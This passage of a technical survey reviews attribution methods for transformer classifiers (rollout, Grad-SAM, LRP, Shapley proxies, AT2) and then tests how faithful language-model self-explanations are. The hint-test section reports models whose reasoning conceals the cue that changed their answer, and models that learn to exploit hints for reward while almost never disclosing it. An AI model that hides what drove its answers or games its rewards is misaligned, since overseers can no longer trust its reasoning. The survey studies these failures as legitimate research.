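$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

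Information from token 1 can stay at position 1 in both layers (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) or go to position 2 and come back (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Token 1 therefore scores 0.51, and the same calculation gives token 2 a score of 0.49. The last layer's raw weights are 0.40 and 0.60, so rollout reverses the ranking.

The reversal comes entirely from the identity matrix. Without it, the product gives scores of 0.44 and 0.56, in the same order as the raw weights. If the residual connection had a share of 40% instead of 50%, the scores would be 0.46 and 0.54, and the ranking would not flip. Rollout assumes a 50% share at every position in every layer, but the real share depends on the lengths of the vectors.

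Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and position 1. Token 1 gets 0.6 by the direct route and 0.3 through position 2, or 0.9 in total. Token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The scores don't add up to 1 because the method calculates each one separately.

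Rollout needs only a forward pass and a little arithmetic. With d layers and n tokens, the number of steps grows with dn² for rollout and with d²n⁴ for flow. For a 12-layer model and a 512-token text, dn² is about 3 million and d²n⁴ is about 10 trillion.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the prediction should depend on "key". They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word token, ranked the tokens by how much this changed the prediction, and compared this ranking with the attention from [CLS]. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so in this model using the first layer instead of the last helped almost as much as tracing the weights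 back.

The improvement almost disappeared when DistilBERT classified the sentiment of film-review sentences. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and it varied far more between sentences than between methods. Rollout and flow also favour early tokens in a decoder, where every later position can attend to them.

### Adding the effect on the label

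Rollout gives the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain, because it stops before the output layer. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that it can explain only the features that the encoder extracts. Gradients can add the missing step, since they measure how strongly the score for a class responds to each attention weight. The simplest version, Grad-SAM, sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies the rest by the attention weights, and averages over L layers and H heads. Eggen and colleagues write it as

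$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{lh}\odot\max(0,G^{lh})$$

where A holds a head's attention weights, G holds their gradients, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

In the earlier single-head example with "the", "film" and "dull", the gradient for each attention weight is the word's push towards "positive", so the products are the exact contributions of 0.07, 0.12 and −0.54. When the label being explained is "negative", the signs reverse and Grad-SAM keeps only "dull". That is the right word, but the map doesn't show that "the" and "film" counted against the label.

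In a deep network the product is no longer exact, because a gradient describes only a tiny change in a weight. Grad-SAM also gives each position's score to the token that started there, without tracing how the layers mixed the tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, dealt with the mixing by combining gradients with rollout. They also replaced the attention weights in the formula with relevance scores:

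$$\bar A_l=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\,(G_l\odot R_l)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A_L\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1$$

The plus sign means that negative products are set to zero. R holds the relevance of each attention weight. To compute it, the method assigns a total relevance of 1 to the chosen class and passes it backwards through the network in proportion to what each part contributed.

The proportional rule for dividing relevance causes problems at two kinds of step. If a residual connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into scores of 100 and −99. The total is still right, but the individual scores are far too large in magnitude. If a layer multiplies two numbers, such as an attention weight and a value, the rule gives each factor the full relevance of the product, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues rescale the scores in both cases to keep the total fixed.

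Their strongest evidence comes from images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, starting with those each explanation method ranked most important, and measured a vision transformer's average accuracy. It was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 24.0% with raw attention (lower is better). A version of their method that used only the last attention layer reached 18.0%, so most of the improvement came from combining gradients with relevance rather than tracing relevance through all the layers.

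Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and compared the tokens each method scored highest with passages that people had marked. Their method matched these passages better than the alternatives at every cut-off from 10 to 80 tokens. This comparison tests whether the explanations are plausible to people, but doesn't show whether they are more faithful to the classifier. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) refined the approach by separating out the relevance that passes through heads it identifies as important.

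### Propagating relevance to the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) carries the relevance all the way back to the input vectors, so it doesn't need an attention map as its final result. An early application to transformers, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), stopped partway because its aim was to measure the importance of heads. In a linear layer, input i receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

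where $x_i w_{ij}$ is what it contributed to output j. In practice, a small constant prevents division by zero.

Attention is harder because the tokens determine both the value vectors and the weights that multiply them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that multiplying gradients by inputs doesn't preserve the total relevance in a transformer, and that attention heads and LayerNorm need their own rules. Its rule for attention, now known as CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the value vectors and the weights, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

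You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared the two. In the example with "the", "film" and "dull", CP-LRP gives the value vectors the exact contributions of 0.07, 0.12 and −0.54. AttnLRP gives them half of that and sends the other half through the softmax with the rule

$$R_{z_j}=z_j\Big(R_{\alpha_j}-\alpha_j\sum_k R_{\alpha_k}\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is the score from which the softmax computes the weight $\alpha_j$. If the three scores are 2, 1 and 0, they receive a relevance of 0.30, 0.10 and 0. Adding 5 to every score leaves the weights and the prediction unchanged, but now the rule gives 1.05, 0.63 and −1.27. "Dull" goes from no relevance by this route to the largest amount, although nothing about the prediction is different.

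You et al. found a similar problem in the equal split, whose scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies numbers. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the equal split gives 6 each to 2 and 3, and 12 to 4. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, 2 gets 12, and 3 and 4 get 6 each. Yet setting any one of the numbers to zero would remove the whole 24 in any order. In two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither classifier had a softmax, which prevents this direct comparison in a real transformer.

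They then tested the methods on BERT classifiers. In the table, the deletion gap is the model's average output when they removed the least important tokens first, minus its average output when they removed the most important first. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
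| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Both kinds of LRP did much better than rollout. Integrated gradients also takes the whole network into account but did worst, so covering more of the network doesn't guarantee a better explanation.

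Holding the attention weights constant brought the scores much closer to leave-one-out on SST, mainly because of the middle and late layers. You et al. treat leave-one-out as the ground truth, which is questionable here. On IMDB, leave-one-out's deletion gap is less than half that of either LRP method, probably because long reviews repeat their evidence, which removing one word at a time misses. The deletion gaps of AttnLRP and CP-LRP are close, and each method does better on one dataset. CP-LRP still looks like the better default for BERT, since it is simpler and avoids the problem with the softmax rule. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) likewise found that, on the language model Mistral, a rule designed for attention heads was more faithful than an equal split.

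LRP takes little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a close equivalent of AttnLRP in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a gradient computed with modified rules. The main practical difficulty is that every type of layer needs a suitable rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward networks. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the operations in the computation graph that software already builds to compute gradients, so the method is not tied to one architecture.

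### Splitting each vector into contributions

Another approach works forwards and keeps a record of how much of each vector comes from each input token. Let $x_{i,k}$ be the part of position i's vector that comes from token k. For one head with fixed attention weights, and leaving out LayerNorm and constant terms, the layer preserves the split exactly:

$$x'_{i,k}=x_{i,k}+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_{j,k})$$

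Here f is the linear map through the value and output matrices. The calculation includes the residual connection at its actual size, whereas rollout assumes a size for it. ALTI, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), builds on rollout but replaces the attention weights with the tokens' contributions to each attention block.

The feed-forward network has no such natural split. In the earlier example, "not" and "good" produced an output of 0.6 together but nothing alone. Crediting each word with 0.3 gives the correct total, but removing either word would remove the whole 0.6. So credits that add up exactly to the output may not predict the effect of deleting a word.

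In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) measured this on a small transformer designed for exact explanations. The model uses only products, sums and divisions, and the explanation holds the divisors fixed. Integrated gradients then split the amount by which the class probability exceeds a fixed baseline into word contributions, which add up to that amount to 13 decimal places. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, using e-SNLI, a dataset in which people have highlighted the words that matter.

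Deleting the word with the largest contribution changed the model's answer for 44% of the sentence pairs, compared with 53% for the best possible choice of word. Plain gradient × input on the same model reached 43%, and leave-one-out did better than both. The exact method had a clearer advantage among the lowest-ranked words. Deleting the bottom five changed 1% of answers, compared with 6% when the explanation let the divisors vary.

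The model's attention weights matched the human highlights as well as the exact contributions did, but accounted for its answers less well. DeYoung and colleagues found the same combination of plausibility and weak faithfulness in clinical-trial articles. The model is unusual, though, with only 1.5 million parameters and no softmax. It was also no more accurate than a model that ignores word order, so the task may not have required much from attention.

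### Shapley values for a proxy

SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, runs the classifier on many masked copies of a text. Eggen and colleagues avoid this by replacing the classifier with a proxy, a simpler function that gives a value to every set of tokens. They calculate it from the gradient-weighted attention matrix M, which takes one forward and one backward pass. In the simplest version, the value of a set S is

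$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}M_{\text{CLS},i}$$

Another version adds up the entries between every pair of tokens in both directions, and a third uses only the larger entry of each pair.

In the [CLS] version, a token adds the same amount to every set, so its Shapley value is proportional to its own entry in M, as Eggen and colleagues note. In the version with pairs, the Shapley value reduces to half of the gradient-weighted attention that a token gives and receives, plus a small correction. Only the third version needs the sum over all possible sets.

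They tested the methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news. The table gives comprehensiveness scores (higher is better). Its scale differs from the earlier tables' because the scores are averaged over different cut-offs.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from [CLS], averaged over all layers and heads | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
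| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The [CLS] version did about as well as SHAP on SST-2, better on IMDb and worse on AG News, and it needed far less computation. On sufficiency, SHAP was slightly better on SST-2 and clearly better on the other two datasets. This is a good result for attention, but the Shapley calculation contributed nothing to it. The [CLS] version and Grad-SAM use the same matrix, but Grad-SAM adds up attention from every position, while the [CLS] version takes only the row that leads to the label.

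The third version did need Shapley values, which it had to approximate on longer texts. On IMDb, with 100 randomly chosen sets per text, it scored 0.059, barely above random. A better way of choosing the sets raised this to 0.120, still about half the score of the [CLS] version.

Shapley values are guaranteed, among other things, to add up to the value of the full set and to give equal scores to tokens with equal effects. When the calculation uses a proxy, those guarantees apply to the proxy rather than to the classifier. In the earlier review "a dull, tedious film", the classifier's own Shapley value for each adjective is 0.25. Suppose the proxy gives each adjective a value of 0.05, the effect of deleting it alone. The proxy's Shapley values are then 0.05 each and add up to its total of 0.10. They don't reflect that each word can stand in for the other, because a proxy that only adds up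 separate values cannot represent this, however exact the calculation.

Eggen and colleagues accept that their scores approximate the classifier only as well as the proxy does. They assume that attention is the main route by which information reaches the output, and that weights multiplied by their positive gradients estimate influence reasonably well. Attention flow has a similar limitation. Eggen and colleagues cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) that flow scores are Shapley values, but the payoff in that game is flow through the attention graph, which doesn't include the label.

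Their other method concerns concepts rather than single words. It starts with TCAV, which tests whether a human concept such as "striped" pushes a model towards a class such as "zebra". A simple classifier learns to separate examples of the concept from other examples, which gives a direction v in the model's vector space. The gradient then shows whether moving a token's vector in that direction raises the class score. Eggen and colleagues multiply the result for each token by its average attention weight from [CLS]:

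$$S_i=\bar\alpha_{\text{CLS},i}\,(\nabla_i\cdot v)$$

Eggen and colleagues add attention because information about the concept spreads over most tokens in deeper layers, while the attention from [CLS] becomes more selective. They tested this only on images. The scores differed from those of ordinary TCAV, but they could not say which were better because they had no correct answer to compare them with. The spotted areas had positive scores in one photograph of a dalmatian, but some had negative scores in another. Using the method on text would require a collection of examples for each concept.

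### Learning which heads matter

Averaging over heads treats them all as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient θ for each head. Their method, AT2, explains which parts of an input influenced a text generator's answer. The score for a token s is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head h in layer l gives to s, averaged over the generated tokens.

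Suppose one head gives "the" 0.8 and "dull" 0.1, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The plain average is 0.55 for "the" and 0.35 for "dull". Weighting the heads by 0.1 and 0.9 instead changes the scores to 0.35 and 0.55, so "dull" now ranks first, although the attention weights are the same.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 altered versions of each of 2,000 examples, hiding each token with a probability of one half. They recorded how probable the model's original answer was in each version, then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens tracked that probability as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model, and explaining a new answer doesn't require hiding any more tokens.

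AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One test removed the five highest-scoring parts of the input, and the other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 consistently did better than both averaged attention and gradients. It roughly matched a much slower method that fits new scores to every example, using at least 32 forward passes for each. Averaged attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked well. Averaged attention therefore fails partly because averaging can obscure better information in the individual heads.

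Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions did about as well on other tasks as coefficients learned from those tasks. In a timing test on Llama, AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass and less than an eighth as long as a backward pass, including the time to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations don't store. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to remove less important passages before a model answered a question, and the answers improved.

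These results need some caution because AT2 and LIME both learn from random deletions, which gives them an advantage when explanations are judged by deletions. Adding up token scores also cannot represent interactions between words, such as "not" and "good". Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then produces. A sentiment classifier may similarly attend to both praise and criticism. AT2 gives each head one coefficient for all tokens, so it could separate praise from criticism only if different heads attend to them.

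These experiments do not show that AT2 works on fine-tuned classifiers. The idea should transfer easily, since BERT-base would need only 144 coefficients for the attention from [CLS], and the probability of the label could replace the probability of the answer. ExpNet also learns to interpret a classifier's attention, but it is trained to predict rationales rather than the effects of removing input.

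### How much still depends on attention

AT2 is the strongest evidence that attention weights are a source of information, because its scores use only those weights and one fixed number per head. Rollout and flow also rely on attention alone, but their small improvement on DistilBERT and rollout's weak results on BERT give little reason to use them for classifiers.

It is less clear how much the weights contribute to gradient-weighted attention. Adding gradients to the attention from [CLS] raised comprehensiveness on SST-2 from 0.134 to 0.227, but Eggen and colleagues didn't test the gradients without the weights. In a few sentences, they compared the weights and the gradients with the joint effects of pairs of words. The raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with these effects, while the gradients correlated more strongly. The gradients may therefore account for most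 of the improvement.

The formula of Chefer and colleagues has no separate term for the attention weights, although the relevance scores depend on them. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, describes the method as a move beyond showing attention. CP-LRP and the forward decomposition use the weights to calculate how much of each value vector goes to each position, but take the weights as given. They can show that "dull" contributed −0.54, but not why the head gave it a weight of 0.090. AttnLRP is meant to explain the weight as well, but its softmax rule causes problems.

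*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* argues that attention itself should be the final result, and includes a version that uses the absolute size of the gradients to remove the classifier's influence. This version may be useful for studying where a transformer attends, but someone who wants to know why a review was labelled "negative" needs that influence. For an existing BERT classifier, CP-LRP and gradient-weighted attention from [CLS] are the better-supported choices, and both need little more computation than a backward pass.

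## How faithful are explanations written by language models?

A language model can explain a classifier's decision with a sentence such as "The review calls the film dull and tedious" instead of a list of scores. Whether that sentence reflects how the classifier made its decision depends on what information the language model had about the classifier.

### Who explains which model

Take the earlier classifier that predicts "negative" from a website's name, and a review that contains both that name and the word "dull".

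If the classifier is itself a language model, it can write a self-explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the same parameters then produce both the label and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on its own decision process or simulate it. But nothing forces it to do so, and the text it generates may simply resemble the reasons people usually give for disliking a film.

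BERT outputs only a label, so another model has to write the explanation. A language model given several hundred reviews with BERT's labels, including some that differ only in the website's name, can infer that the name affects the label. These examples are evidence about BERT's behaviour, but not about the heads and layers that produce it.

Often the language model receives much less, only one review and the label "negative". Its explanation will probably mention "dull", because that word would lead the language model itself to choose the label. GPT-4 received only this much in Lu and Ma's test, so it could guess the obvious words but could not detect that a classifier relied on something like a website's name.

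Most of the experiments below test self-explanations, where the explainer has the best access to the explained model.

### One review, four kinds of explanation

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its prompts with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The highlighted words and the edit in the table come from that paper, and the other two explanations were invented for this report.

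| Form | Explanation of "negative" | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The reviewer found the plot unoriginal and lost interest. | See whether it helps a reader predict other answers |
| Highlighted words | dull, predictable, failed, engage | Remove the words and classify again |
| Counterfactual edit | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | Classify the edited review |
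| Step-by-step reasoning | "Dull" and "predictable" are criticisms and nothing is praise, so the answer is negative. | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also covers redaction, in which the model itself blanks out the important words.

A model writes step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought, before its answer, so the answer can depend on it. The other forms of explanation usually come after the answer. Even reasoning that comes first can leave out whatever steered the model towards its answer.

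### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers add a hint to the question that may change the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When asked which culture people once called the temple-mound builders, the model correctly chose "Mississippian". When the prompt also stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was "Hohokam", the model switched. In one response, it wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam culture was associated with temple mounds and never mentioned the professor.

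The researcher keeps only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer and calculates

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Because the hint was the only change to the prompt, it probably caused the switch. But some switches are accidental. Chua and Evans found that answers changed 1–5% of the time without the cue having any effect. *CRoS* (2026) makes accidental switches less likely by using open-ended questions that the model otherwise answers correctly and hints that suggest a wrong answer. A model is unlikely to give that particular wrong answer by chance.

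Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased models such as GPT-3.5 by suggesting answers or by using patterns in the position of the correct option. The models' answers followed these cues, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the cues. Those models were not reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering.

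In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more faithful. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

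These rates are low, but they may still be an improvement on ordinary language models. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Chua and Evans measured disclosure rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks the reasoning training. Reasoning models from the Qwen and Gemini families reached 47% and 68%, while no non-reasoning model exceeded 13%. Whether a reasoning model discloses an influence evidently depends on the influence, since every model's rate was close to zero when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

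### How much depends on the hint and the judge

Young's own study is much broader, testing 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six categories of hint. The five hints that consisted of added text produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active for each token explained almost none of this variation (R² = 0.07).

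Young scored the same responses with a second procedure, which first searched for keywords such as "professor" and then sent only the responses without a match to a panel of three other language models.

| What the hint stated | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
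| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search counts any reference to the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor but gives other grounds for the answer can pass the keyword search but should fail the stricter test.

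A disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the hint was worded and what the judge counted as acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model account for the difference. The higher rate is therefore not evidence of progress.

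Which text the user sees also matters. In a cruder keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answer only about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the information. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it, and a short answer leaves out most things. But a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

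### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text omits most of what happens in a transformer. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test in every setting. They then replaced the failed reasoning with three dots. This changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The reasoning had therefore influenced those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

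They also sampled many explanations per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or in the form of black squares beside an answer, sampling more explanations hardly raised the chance that one would mention the hint.

The distinction is sound, but it helps little when someone receives a single explanation. Replacing the reasoning with dots shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it states the real reason. A model can write a false argument for "Hohokam" because of the professor, and that argument can then lead it to answer "Hohokam".

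An explanation can leave out a factor that influenced the answer, but it can also mention one that had no influence. A disclosure rate can't detect the second error because it only counts questions on which the answer changed. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore trains models to mention an inserted factor if and only if it changed the decision. A related measure is the correlation between a factor's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation.

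Suppose someone inserts a factor into 100 questions and it changes 20 answers. A model that mentions the factor in 18 of those 20 explanations has a disclosure rate of 90%. If it also mentions the factor in 72 of the other 80, the correlation between mentioning the factor and the factor changing the answer is zero, because the model mentions it 90% of the time in both groups. If it does so in only 8 of the 80, the correlation is 0.73. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends the comparison to concepts already in the question. It estimates how much each concept affects the answer and how much the model's explanations imply that it does.

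Training can also make disclosure worse. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed even the wrong hints, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training substantially raised the disclosure rate, so such omissions are not inevitable in written reasoning.

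### Removing or editing the words

When a self-explanation names particular words, a tester can check it by removing them. Madsen and colleagues first ask a language model to classify a review, then ask which words it needs to determine the sentiment. They replace those words with a marker for redacted text and ask for the sentiment again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model gives the same sentiment as before, it didn't need the words it listed. Unlike comprehensiveness, this check doesn't require output probabilities, which many commercial language models don't provide.

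For a counterfactual edit, they ask the model to make the review's sentiment positive with as few changes as possible, then have it classify the edited review. This second classification has to happen in a new conversation. Otherwise the model may answer "positive" only because the earlier prompt asked for a positive review.

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the form of explanation. On IMDB reviews, counterfactual edits were the most faithful form for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral 7B, and redactions for Falcon 40B. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, edits were faithful only on IMDB, and word lists only on two other tasks. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

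Larger and newer models are much better at making edits that change their own label. In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues published results for ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and e-SNLI. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own label only 3% of the time, compared with 82% for the 70-billion-parameter version. For Qwen, the rate rose from 17% to 94%. On e-SNLI, it rose from 22% to 87% for Llama and from 53% to 94% for Qwen. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

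Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the decisive words before editing them. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a larger share of the edits then fell within passages that people had marked as evidence, but the edits changed the label more often in only 11. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the edits became more plausible but less faithful, as the share within the marked evidence rose from 43% to 60% while the rate of changed labels fell from 92% to 82%.

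The 94% rate is less impressive than it sounds because the test is fairly easy for a good writer. The edit in the table above replaces every criticism with praise, which would change the label given by nearly any sentiment classifier, including BERT, so the writer needs no special knowledge of the model. The edit also doesn't show whether "dull" alone would have been enough for the label "negative". Madsen and colleagues accept that a model could pass without knowing anything about itself if it imitates people well both when classifying and when editing. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue more generally that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

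*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. It also notes that asking a model for an explanation can make its predictions worse. The model may then explain a different answer from the one it would have given without the request.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Free-text explanations often don't name specific words that a tester could remove from the input to check them. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, instead asked whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, which is called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

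On yes/no questions that require several facts, readers correctly inferred GPT-4's answers from its explanations 81–84% of the time. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly better than those written after it. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it helped readers predict the model's answers, so choosing the most convincing explanations would not have made those predictions more accurate.

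Chen and colleagues also made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. The share of correct inferences fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which is worse than random guessing. Asking a language model to justify another model's label is therefore risky, because it will produce an argument even for a label it would have rejected.

An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret when readers might have guessed correctly without the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) therefore had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. People became much more confident but only slightly more accurate, which is a problem if the explanations are meant to help them decide when to rely on a model. The study was small, though, and the explanations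 helped more on some kinds of changed question. When language models acted as readers, the explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker.

### The best evidence for self-explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this kind on recent models. They argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models are misled by fewer hints. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20–45% of runs on average, so the tests still have some use, at least for open models.

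They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for one of two answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Most of the related questions came from real records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the answers with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

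$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 0.06 out of a possible 0.20. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% was not always possible, since a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations produced a gain of 36%, while the best possible predictor would have gained 78%.

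Any sensible explanation might have helped, so these gains don't yet show that a model's explanations contain special information about that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table covers the three strongest models in each family.

| Explained models | Gain from self-explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
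|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning first, so access to an earlier chain of thought can't fully explain it. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decisions.

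Mayne and colleagues found real evidence that self-explanations have an advantage, but it is small, since a different model's explanations gave around nine-tenths of the gain. That other model was explaining its own matching answer and had not studied how the explained model treats other inputs. The experiment doesn't show whether an outside explainer with hundreds of the explained model's answers would do better or worse than a self-explanation. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from inputs and outputs.

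Explanations helped on average, but 6–15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve. The average gain was 6% on such moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes. Within the Qwen family, larger models gave better explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

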